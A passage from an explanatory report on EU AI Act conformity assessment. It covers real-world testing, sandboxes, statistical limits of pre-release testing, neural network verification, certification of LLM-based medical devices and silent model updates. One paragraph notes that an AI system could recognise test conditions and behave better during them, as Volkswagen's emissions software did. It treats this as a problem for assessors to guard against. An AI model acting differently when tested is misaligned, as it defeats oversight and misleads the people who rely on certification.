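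ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. That goes further than the trial allows. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The researchers had designed the trial to find out whether AI support was no worse than two radiologists by more than a set margin, and it passed that test. For a health service short of radiologists, this is a valuable result even without the 12%.

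MASAI supports its conclusion much more directly than a test score could. The women came from an ordinary screening programme, radiologists worked with the AI as they would in practice, and the researchers counted later cancers as well as judgements of the images. However, fewer interval cancers would not prove that fewer women die, and a comparison with two radiologists cannot show how much the AI would add in a country where only one reads each mammogram.

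The trial needed more than 100,000 women, and the researchers had to follow them for two years to count the interval cancers. Recruitment began in 2021, with funders including the Cancer Foundation and Lund University, and the final results appeared in January 2026. The AI was already on sale, so even this trial did not provide evidence before release. If regulators had required the trial first, the company would have waited nearly five years to sell software that it could probably have improved several times in the meantime.

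### Testing in real conditions before the sale

A provider can study a system in use before selling it. The AI Act calls this testing in real-world conditions, and a trial that follows the rules does not count as placing the system on the market, so the provider doesn't need a conformity assessment first. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) notes that the Act generally exempts research and testing before the sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. The X-ray company can run its software on stored images without approval under the Act, but it needs approval to try the software on current patients.

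*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July amendment, extended this option to products covered by Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. Previously it was open only to the uses in Annex III. The rules on clinical investigations still apply to medical devices.

*Article 60*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the conditions for testing. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, and if the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. The provider is liable for any damage.

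For the X-ray company, a year might be enough. If a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day and 2% show a collapsed lung, it sees about 730 cases a year. It could switch the software on in randomly chosen weeks and off in the others, and compare how long patients wait for treatment. That would test the claim the company wants to make, though probably not whether fewer patients die. For breast screening, a year is too short to count interval cancers, unless the authority accepts that the test ends when the radiologists stop using the AI and that follow-up can continue afterwards.

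The safeguards also make the test less like ordinary use. Someone who arrives unconscious after a car crash can't consent, and Article 60 makes an exception to consent only for law enforcement, so the test would exclude such patients. Although staff can ignore an alarm, they can't undo a two-hour delay for a patient whose X-ray the software moved down the list. A careful authority might therefore insist that someone read every X-ray promptly during the trial, which would remove much of the delay that the software could shorten or cause. The qualified people overseeing the test are also likely to be more attentive than tired night staff using the software three years later.

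A similar difficulty would arise with a hiring tool. If the employer has to be able to reverse every rejection, a recruiter will probably need to review the rejected applications. The provider would then learn how often the recruiter disagrees with the tool, but less about what happens when an employer uses the tool to avoid reading those applications, which is presumably the reason for buying it.

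The factory press falls under the new Article 60a, because machinery is now in Section B of Annex I. Each member state decides whether to allow real-world tests of such products. A state that allows them must notify the Commission of its framework and require an agreed plan. Most of the conditions in Article 60 still apply, including consent and the time limit, but the system's outputs no longer have to be reversible. Dropping that requirement is sensible for a machine that has to stop at once when a hand comes too close. However, crushed hands are so rare that a year's trial on twenty presses would probably record no injuries with or without the camera. The manufacturer could measure how reliably the press stops, but would have to infer from this that fewer workers will get hurt.

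### What a sandbox can add

In a regulatory sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. The July amendment gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have at least one running. The AI Office may set up another for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

A sandbox may consist only of legal advice and tests on stored data, without involving any patients or job applicants, in which case it adds little evidence about how the system works in use. But its plan can also include real-world testing, and the authority may allow such a test to run longer than Article 60 normally permits. A sandbox is therefore the more promising route for a purpose that takes years to demonstrate, such as catching cancers earlier, if the authority has the staff to supervise a trial for that long.

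At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and their results. Notified bodies must take it into account favourably, although it does not prove conformity. A notified body should check what the authority actually supervised, because an exit report could cover six months of legal advice or six months of use in three hospitals. The hospital deciding whether to buy the X-ray software may be unable to check this, because the report becomes public only if the provider agrees.

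## How much a test before release can prove

Some failures are so rare that an affordable test will probably miss them. If the camera on the factory press overlooked one hand in 50,000, a technician could test it for a week and never see it fail. She would then have to work out how high its failure rate might still be, which depends mainly on the number of trials.

### A test without failures

Let *p* be the chance that the camera fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely such a run is, so statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound, the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

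Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the camera might still fail once in 100. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the technician needs about 30,000 clean trials, which take 83 hours at one every ten seconds. If the camera fails once during the test, she needs about 47,000 trials in total.

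The trials have to be independent. Waving the same glove at the same height 30,000 times mostly repeats one trial, so the technician has to vary the sleeves, the lighting and the dirt on the lens roughly as they vary in the factory.

The 95% means that a camera failing exactly once in 10,000 trials would pass this test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the camera is good enough. A camera with a failure rate of 1 in 30,000, three times better than required, would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only 37% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the manufacturer needs a camera that fails about once in 285,000 trials, or a longer test that allows for a few failures.

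### Measuring a sensitivity

The X-ray software misses collapsed lungs often enough for a tester to count the misses, so the difficulty is measuring the miss rate precisely. If the true sensitivity is *p* and the test set contains *n* collapsed lungs, the measured sensitivity has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of tests give a result within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the tester needs about 384 cases, from solving 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/*n*) = 0.03. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

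The company's result of 460 out of 500 therefore has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The true sensitivity on patients like those in the test plausibly lies between 89.6% and 94.4%.

Healthy patients add nothing to an estimate of how often the system detects a collapsed lung. If 1% of the people X-rayed have one, a company that collects X-rays from consecutive patients needs about 38,400 people to find 384 cases. Taking 384 known cases from an archive can save much of that work, but doctors tend to have recorded the cases they could see, so archived cases may be easier to detect than those found among consecutive patients.

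Each subgroup needs enough cases of its own. The company's larger test set has 12 collapsed lungs among patients over 80. If the software flags 11 of them, its measured sensitivity is 92%, but the true figure could be from about 62% to nearly 100%. To measure sensitivity to within 3 percentage points for this group alone, the company again needs 384 cases. If 6% of the people X-rayed are over 80, and 1% of those over 80 have a collapsed lung, it would have to collect X-rays from 640,000 consecutive patients. An assessor who reads "92% in patients over 80" should first ask how many cases the figure is based on.

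### Three million comparisons from 2,450 people

A face recognition system makes a false match when it identifies two different people as the same person. By the same 3/*n* rule, a provider that claims a false match rate below one in a million needs about three million comparisons of different people without a false match. It can get these from a few thousand people by comparing each person with all the others. A group of *N* people yields *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 2,450 people yield 3,000,025.

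But these pairs are not independent, since every person appears in 2,449 of them. Suppose one person in 2,000 has a face that the system confuses with 1% of everyone else. About one pair in 1,000 includes such a person, so the overall false match rate is about ten in a million, ten times the claimed limit. In three million independent comparisons, the provider would expect 30 false matches and would almost certainly see at least one. But there is a 29% chance that none of the 2,450 people has such a face. The provider would then see no false matches in three million comparisons and honestly report a rate that is far too low.

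If the provider used each of the 2,450 people only once, it would have 1,225 independent pairs, enough to support a false match rate below about 1 in 400. Three million independent pairs would require six million people. The evidence from 2,450 people is worth somewhere between 1,225 and three million independent pairs, depending on how much the error rate varies from face to face. An assessor can ask for the number of people as well as the number of comparisons, and for a margin of error that treats people, not pairs, as the sample. Public tests with much larger photo collections also help.

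The false match rate also depends on which pairs of people the test compares. A system rarely confuses a young woman with an old man, so a test full of such pairs will give a lower rate than one that compares people of the same sex, age and origin.

Even if a system's true false-match rate is one in a million, it can make frequent errors in use. A camera that checks 10,000 passers-by a day against a list of 1,000 people makes ten million comparisons and would produce about ten false matches a day.

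### Failures too rare to wait for

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would be far too high for an aircraft's flight controls. For civil airliners, engineers most often quote a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not consider this target excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

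A test without failures can demonstrate only limited reliability. If all a tester knows about a program is that it has run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To establish an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

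Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

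Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough, because testers first find those that cause frequent failures, and each further improvement takes longer. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in another program's failure data and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

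Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a system has to make one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The X-ray software is a little like this, since a computer can run through a year of stored images overnight. But they add that somebody must determine whether each answer is correct, and for X-rays that is the expensive part. Testers will run out of X-rays with reliably labelled collapsed lungs long before they run out of computing time.

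Most products do not need failure rates as low as aviation's. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Quantifying reliability seems worthwhile for the press camera, because an 83-hour test is a small burden compared with a crushed hand and gives the assessor a reliability figure that an audit of procedures cannot provide.

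### What 271 million miles can show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

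That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, researchers would have to observe 96 deaths to measure its death rate to within 20%. This would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the best-case figure. Waymo says this is still too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and a fleet no safer than the national rate would record one or none about a fifth of the time. The total also combines many software versions. Waymo covered these miles with a service already open to the public, so they do not count as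 a test before release.

More frequent harms are much easier to measure. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The independent result is useful because, as critics point out, much of the available data comes from Waymo or its research partners (Quartz, 2026).

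It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a fleet that injures fewer people if the same kinds of crash cause both deaths and injuries. A driverless car, however, might avoid nearly all ordinary collisions but, once in a few hundred million miles, do something no human driver would do.

### Evidence from outside the test

A notified body usually already knows something about a system before testing it, because it has read the provider's file and audited its procedures. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, made a similar point when objecting to Kalra and Paddock's calculation. He argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to people's existing confidence.

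Evidence from the design and the audit can reduce the number of trials an assessor needs. Suppose this evidence makes her 90% sure that the press camera fails only once in a million trials, and the only alternative she considers is one failure in 1,000. A camera with the higher failure rate would get through 3,000 trials without a failure 5% of the time, while one with the lower rate would almost always do so. After 3,000 clean trials, she can be more than 99% sure of the one-in-a-million rate. Without the earlier evidence, she would need three million clean trials to support that rate.

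If the alternative is instead one failure in 100,000, the worse camera would survive the same test 97% of the time, so her confidence stays at about 90%. The test has ruled out a gross fault, but her belief about rare faults still comes almost entirely from the audit. The same contributor conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

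A company's record is limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. If its last *n* products all met their reliability targets and an assessor has no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%, which would be encouraging for X-ray software but alarmingly low for aircraft controls. The formula also applies only if the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure similarity for software.

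Simulation lets a developer concentrate on rare events without driving millions of miles to encounter them. It can handle a system as large as a complete driverless car. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is direct evidence about deaths, which the road data lack. However, the crashes all involved human drivers, so they could not include a new kind of mistake that only the software would make. A million simulated runs without a failure also limit the failure rate only in the simulator, and someone still has to show that its pedestrians and wet roads behave like real ones.

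Stress tests work better for steel than for software. A beam that holds 125% of its intended load will also hold 100%, because strain rises steadily with weight. Software has no such continuity, so passing a test on the hardest images does not guarantee that it will pass on easier ones. The X-ray software may flag a barely visible collapsed lung in a blurred image and miss a large one next to a pacemaker. Littlewood and Strigini considered stress testing at best an aid to finding bugs. It can expose faults, as it did in models that had learned different things from the same data.

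Developers of complicated systems often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Waymo writes one before it deploys its cars without drivers, describing the system, the methods and measures used to validate it, and the test results. Crash data collected after deployment then help check whether the argument was right. A safety case can cover a system of any size, including the people and equipment around the AI, but if any necessary step is poorly supported, so is the conclusion.

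The press manufacturer might add a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when a hand breaks one. If the camera and the curtain each fail once in 1,000 approaches, and fail independently, both will fail together once in a million. But if one approach in 10,000 happens in steam thick enough to make both fail, the joint failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. An assessor should spend her time checking whether the failures are independent, because the arithmetic will be correct even if that assumption is wrong.

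Protection from separate equipment is often the best answer to the limits of testing, because the software then doesn't have to be as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, a level that 30,000 trials without a failure can support. Engineers had to get the rest of the safety from other equipment.

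### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sampling. A tool takes a neural network, a range of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. For example, it might try to prove that the software flags every version of an X-ray in which no pixel has changed by more than 1% in brightness. There are far too many such versions to test individually.

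A common method goes through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest values each part can reach. If the alarm score stays above the threshold even at its lowest, the proof is complete. The calculated limits are often too wide. Suppose *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network subtracts *x* from itself. The answer is always 0, but a tool that treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated will get a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up over many layers. Better tools track how the values depend on each other. If that is not enough, they split the problem into smaller cases, but the number of cases can grow until time runs out.

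Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared the leading tools for verifying neural networks on standard problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, scored nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. They still call neural network verification an open problem, despite years of progress.

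Test problems for tools that prove properties of neural networks have included ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and a few hundred neurons each, and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Some large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. Proofs get harder as networks grow and as the range of inputs widens. A tool may therefore be able to prove something about how a large network handles tiny changes to one photograph, but nothing about how a much smaller network handles big changes to its inputs.

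The method suits the press better than the X-ray software. If a small network receives readings of distance and speed, the manufacturer may be able to prove that it outputs a stop command for every combination of readings in the danger zone. But nobody can define mathematically which images show a collapsed lung. The X-ray company can prove that small changes to one labelled image don't change the software's result, but if the software misses the collapsed lung in that image, the proof only shows that it also misses it in the slightly changed versions.

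Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that proofs also have a limit, because they apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real ones. For example, a perfect proof about the press's network does not cover a sensor that has slipped out of position.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network in use. Ladner and colleagues found that earlier contests between verification tools allowed enough tolerance for rounding that a proof and a counterexample to it could, in principle, both have counted as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it met the specification with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network on a fixed setup. An assessor who receives a proof should therefore ask which software and hardware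 it assumes.

### Correct sums, wrong conclusions

All the formulas for test results assume that the test data did not influence the system. Suppose the X-ray software flags 440 of the 500 collapsed lungs in its first test. The engineers study the 60 misses, change the software and test it again on the same images, and it now flags 460. They may have fixed a general weakness, or they may have fitted the software to the quirks of those 60 X-rays. The second result doesn't show which, and its margin of error of 2.4 points is no longer valid. Comparing the training and test patient lists won't reveal the problem, because no test image entered the training set.

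Fresh test data keep a company from tuning its system to the test, and so does a rule that nobody sees the final test until the design is fixed. The 2025 verification contest used such a rule. Participants chose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). An assessor can at least ask how often the company has used its test set and what it changed after each use.

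A company can also get a misleading result by repeating a test until it succeeds. Suppose the press manufacturer tries 20 versions of its camera, each of which fails once in 10,000 trials on average. Any one version has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the manufacturer submits only that version's result, the assessor will see a test with no failures and calculate the bound correctly, but the result will still be misleading because the other versions' tests were left out.

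If the manufacturer had disclosed all 20 versions, it would have needed only to double the length of each test. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5%, it could have allowed each version only a 0.25% chance. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, the bound becomes 6/*n*, and each version needs 60,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. But the assessor can demand the longer test only if she knows about the other 19 versions.

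More trials do not help if the system behaves differently when it detects a test, because every trial then samples only its test behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this until 2015, with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly during them. An AI system could respond to similar cues, such as unusually tidy inputs, whether or not anyone designed it to. Goyal and colleagues found in 2026 that when a developer is dishonest, more queries alone may not expose the problem. An assessor can make a test harder to recognise, for instance by mixing known cases into an ordinary day's X-rays, and can later compare the results with records from normal use.

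## What the certificate covers when components and versions change

A test result applies only to the version tested. A year after its assessment, the X-ray software may have a retrained model, run on a different operating system and receive images from a new scanner, yet still carry the same notified body number next to its CE mark. Whether the hospital can still rely on the assessment depends on what the notified body certified.

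Annex VII, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the certificate to contain the data needed to identify the system and, where applicable, the information others need to control it in use. The annex does not specify what identifies an AI system. A version number is the minimum. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, is better because any change to the file changes the hash. If the certificate listed the hashes of the X-ray company's program and model, a hospital technician could check within minutes whether the software on the server is the certified version.

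But a provider can calculate a hash only for files that it has.

### A product built on another company's model

Suppose a company sells a triage assistant, which asks patients in an emergency department about their symptoms and suggests how soon a doctor should see them. It is a medical device, so a notified body has to assess it. The software sends each patient's answers over the internet to a large language model on a supplier's computers and receives text back. The company did not train the model, but it wrote the instructions sent with each request, compiled a database of medical guidelines, and added fixed rules, such as one that makes chest pain urgent whatever the model suggests.

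The company can document all of its own work and the name of the model version it requests. It can also test the whole assistant, for example by running it on 1,000 past cases and reporting that the assistant agreed with experienced nurses in 930. But the company doesn't know what text the supplier trained the model on, which failures other customers have reported, or what the supplier changed last week.

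Quite a lot can change while a model's name stays the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists the model's parameters, the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model processes), the supplier's hidden instructions and filters, and the software and numerical precision used to run the model. The number of requests the supplier processes together can also affect rounding, and occasionally change an answer.

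As a last resort, the notified body can demand access to a model's parameters, but the triage company cannot hand over parameters it has never had. It is also unclear how far the data requirements in Article 10 reach. Nobody could sensibly show that billions of web pages are "sufficiently representative" of patients in an emergency department, so the assessor will probably have to concentrate on the test cases.

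### What the supplier must hand over

Article 25(4), as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the AI Act. The two companies decide the details. A careful triage company would ask for a fixed model version, several months' notice before the supplier withdraws it, a list of known failures, and a way for the notified body to examine the model. A start-up negotiating with one of the largest technology companies may get only the supplier's standard contract.

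The rule also covers suppliers who publish a general-purpose model under a free licence, although it exempts other free components. It is hard to see how such a supplier would sign an agreement with everyone who downloads the model. A downloaded model would still have a great advantage for the triage company, because the company could store the file, calculate its hash and decide for itself when to change it.

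Article 25(2) covers a different case, in which a company turns a finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk one. The original provider must then supply enough technical documentation for a compliance assessment, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. Model suppliers have no such exemption under Article 25(4), but they can refuse to sell for medical use.

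The amendment made a breach of either rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 25 will start to apply at the same time as the other high-risk rules. Annex III lists emergency triage systems, so the triage company can invoke Article 25 from 2 December 2027, although the high-risk rules will not apply to most other medical AI until August 2028.

General-purpose models have their own rules. Article 53 requires suppliers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to inform companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission supervises these duties, and no notified body assesses the model. If ten companies build medical products on the same model, their notified bodies may ask them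 all the same questions about it, which none of the companies can answer.

### Certified products that contain a language model

Notified bodies have already certified such products under the medical devices law. In 2025, Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment, became the first large language model to get a CE mark as a class IIb device, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* notes that ventilators and infusion pumps are typically in the same class. The model searches a database of validated medical sources instead of drawing only on general knowledge, according to *Medical co-pilot* (2025) by VDE, a German technology association that helped develop the product.

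*World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, summarises a webinar in which the founders described the 18-month assessment. They declared the underlying model, GPT 4.0, as "software of unknown provenance", a category for components whose development the makers of medical software cannot document. They asked the chatbot hundreds of questions repeatedly to check whether its answers were consistent, compared it with specialists, and had medical professionals from different backgrounds try it. They used about 900 questions in all and reported a "safety index" of 0.26. Hardian Health takes this to mean a very low risk of harm but does not explain the scale.

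Testing the complete product was reasonable because doctors see only the final answers, and a tester can count the wrong ones without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. But the count is valid only while the same model produces the answers.

Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* that the company has not published the methods or results of these tests. In June 2025 they ran their own test, asking one version of the chatbot 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines, four times each. It answered 76.2% correctly, 14.6% inaccurately and 6.9% wrongly, and refused three questions about brain death. It did significantly better than eight of the 16 other models and configurations tested, and significantly worse than one, a reasoning model that could search only two neurology websites. The questions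 were already public, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

Kirschner and colleagues warn that users might not notice future updates, which would make their results hard to reproduce. They also suspect that certification slows the adoption of better models. A provider needs updates to keep its product current, but updating freely soon makes its test results outdated.

A second company, Tandem Health, wants to update much more often and keep releasing improvements every day, whereas companies with products in higher risk classes typically switch to quarterly releases. *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* announces a certificate for the company's software, which suggests diagnosis and procedure codes after a patient's visit, and calls the software the second class II product based on a language model.

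### Which changes need a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. A provider can avoid a new assessment by showing that a change affects neither the system's compliance nor its intended purpose, or that the original assessment already covered the change.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after the sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The definition of substantial modification seems to allow the same for a frozen model that the provider retrains from time to time. Much depends on how detailed the provider's plan is. An assessor who reads only "We will retrain the model every quarter" knows when the system will change but not how well it will work afterwards.

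A biometric provider must inform its notified body before making any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides, under point 4.7 of Annex VII, whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. For the X-ray software, the medical devices law applies instead. It broadly requires the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Under both laws, the provider first judges whether a change could have such effects. If it wrongly decides that a change could not, the notified body may not learn of the change until the next audit.

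Article 44 also limits certificates to four years for biometric systems and five for AI in products, and the notified body must reassess the system before extending them. Certificates under the medical devices law also last at most five years. According to a UK government memorandum, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise that law, generally removing the limit but keeping periodic reviews and audits. For software, the reviews probably matter more than the expiry date, because a provider could replace its model several times in five years.

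Systems already on the market when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply remain exempt until their design changes significantly. A recital in the original Act equates such a change with a substantial modification. But these systems have never had an assessment under the Act in which the provider could have planned for later changes, so it is unclear whether routine retraining ends the exemption. A cautious company might postpone a useful improvement to avoid losing it. The triage company could lose its exemption without doing anything, if the supplier's update counts as a significant change in the assistant's design.

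### Agreeing on changes in advance

The United States has a more formal procedure for planned changes. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe each planned modification, explain how it will be developed, tested and released, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application, but it has to apply again for other significant changes.

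For the X-ray software, a plan might allow up to four retrainings a year with images from new types of scanner. The company would have to test each new version on previously unused X-rays of at least 384 collapsed lungs, and could release that version only if it flagged at least 92% of them. If a version failed, the hospitals would keep the old one.

The AI Act recognises planned changes, but the provider's plan for them is part of the technical documentation and needs no separate approval. For a hiring tool, nobody outside the company has to read the plan before the tool is sold. The provider can write a plan that allows a wide range of changes, approve it in its own assessment, and later rely on it to avoid a new assessment.

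The Commission's proposal for medical devices is closer to the American system. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes a manufacturer can make without telling them, changes it must report but can make without approval, and changes that need approval first. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that a change control plan agreed with the notified body could exempt specific changes from prior notification. The proposal is not yet law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote in December. The TÜV-Verband, whose members are German testing organisations that earn money from independent checks, criticises the position of the Parliament's health committee because it would mean fewer of these checks.

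A plan of this kind is easiest to write when the manufacturer controls the change and can measure the result. The triage company cannot predict how its supplier's next model will differ, so it can only promise to test the model before switching to it. The United States has not settled how to regulate such products either. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices drew more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

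### Four changes under the rules

| Change | Is a new assessment necessary? | Who is likely to notice a problem first? |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | No, if the system still meets the requirements | The provider, in its own tests |
| Retraining on new X-rays | Yes, if it affects compliance and no plan covers it | The provider, if it tests each type of scanner |
| More elderly patients | No, if they fit the intended purpose | The hospital |
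| Unannounced update of the supplier's model | Yes, if it affects compliance and no plan covers it | Perhaps nobody |

Suppose the patch fixes a weakness in the program that opens image files. Cybersecurity is one of the Act's requirements, so a patch that improves it "could affect" compliance. Read literally, the Act would make a biometric provider wait for its notified body's decision while attackers exploited the weakness. A more sensible approach is to describe routine patches in the original file and rerun the standard test before each release. If the X-ray software scores all 500 test images exactly as before, the company has good grounds for treating it as the same system. If any score differs, the company should find out why, because the patch may have changed how the program reads pixels.

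Retraining can improve overall sensitivity and still harm some patients. Suppose the current version flags 437 of 475 collapsed lungs on images from fixed scanners and 23 of 25 on images from portable ones, or 460 of 500 in total. The retrained version flags 451 and 19, or 470 in total. Overall sensitivity has risen from 92% to 94%, but sensitivity on portable scanners has fallen from 92% to 76%. This version would still meet a plan that requires only 92% overall. The plan therefore needs a separate minimum for portable scanners. It also needs enough portable cases to test that minimum, because with only 25 the fall could be due to chance.

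The third change is in the mix of patients. Suppose the software flags 93% of collapsed lungs in patients under 80 but 85% in older patients, and a nearby geriatric clinic closes, raising the older group's share of collapsed lungs from 6% to 30%. Overall sensitivity falls from 92.5% to 90.6%, although the software works as well as before in each age group. The certificate remains valid. If the company also offered the software for children, it would change the intended purpose and need a new assessment.

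The supplier's unannounced update is the hardest change to deal with. The definition of a substantial modification can include changes the provider did not make, so the triage assistant might need a new assessment without anyone knowing. A biometric provider in the same position must inform its notified body once it "becomes aware" of the change, so a provider that never checks for changes has nothing to report.

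### Updates that nobody announced

Researchers have measured sudden changes in hosted models. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes giving OpenAI's GPT models the same task, predicting an electronic property of materials, over 18 months. The size of the typical error shifted sharply within one day. The paper traces this shift to a change on 20 November 2024 in the endpoint, the address to which the researchers' software sent requests.

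Requesting a dated version should prevent this, but may not always. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers confirmed that they had used the same procedure and requested the same version, and concluded that only a silent update could plausibly explain the difference. Eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in their own software, and they present the result as a single case.

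The triage company can protect itself by running the same 200 test cases every night. If an update changes the suggested urgency in 3% of cases, the chance that none of the 200 changes is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the company would almost certainly notice by morning. If the update changes only one case in 1,000, the chance of missing it is 82%.

The company must also know how much the answers vary without an update. Kirschner and colleagues found that Prof. Valmed's four answers to the same question received different ratings for 17 of the 130 questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) takes a more sensitive approach by tracking the probabilities a model assigns to possible pieces of text. These can shift even when the answer stays the same, but a customer can track them only if the supplier provides them.

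### Drift in the world outside

Engineers often use "drift" for any decline in performance over time, but it helps to separate changes in the system, such as an update, from changes in the world where it operates. A hash or a nightly test can reveal an update but not a change in the patients, which leaves the files and the test cases the same.

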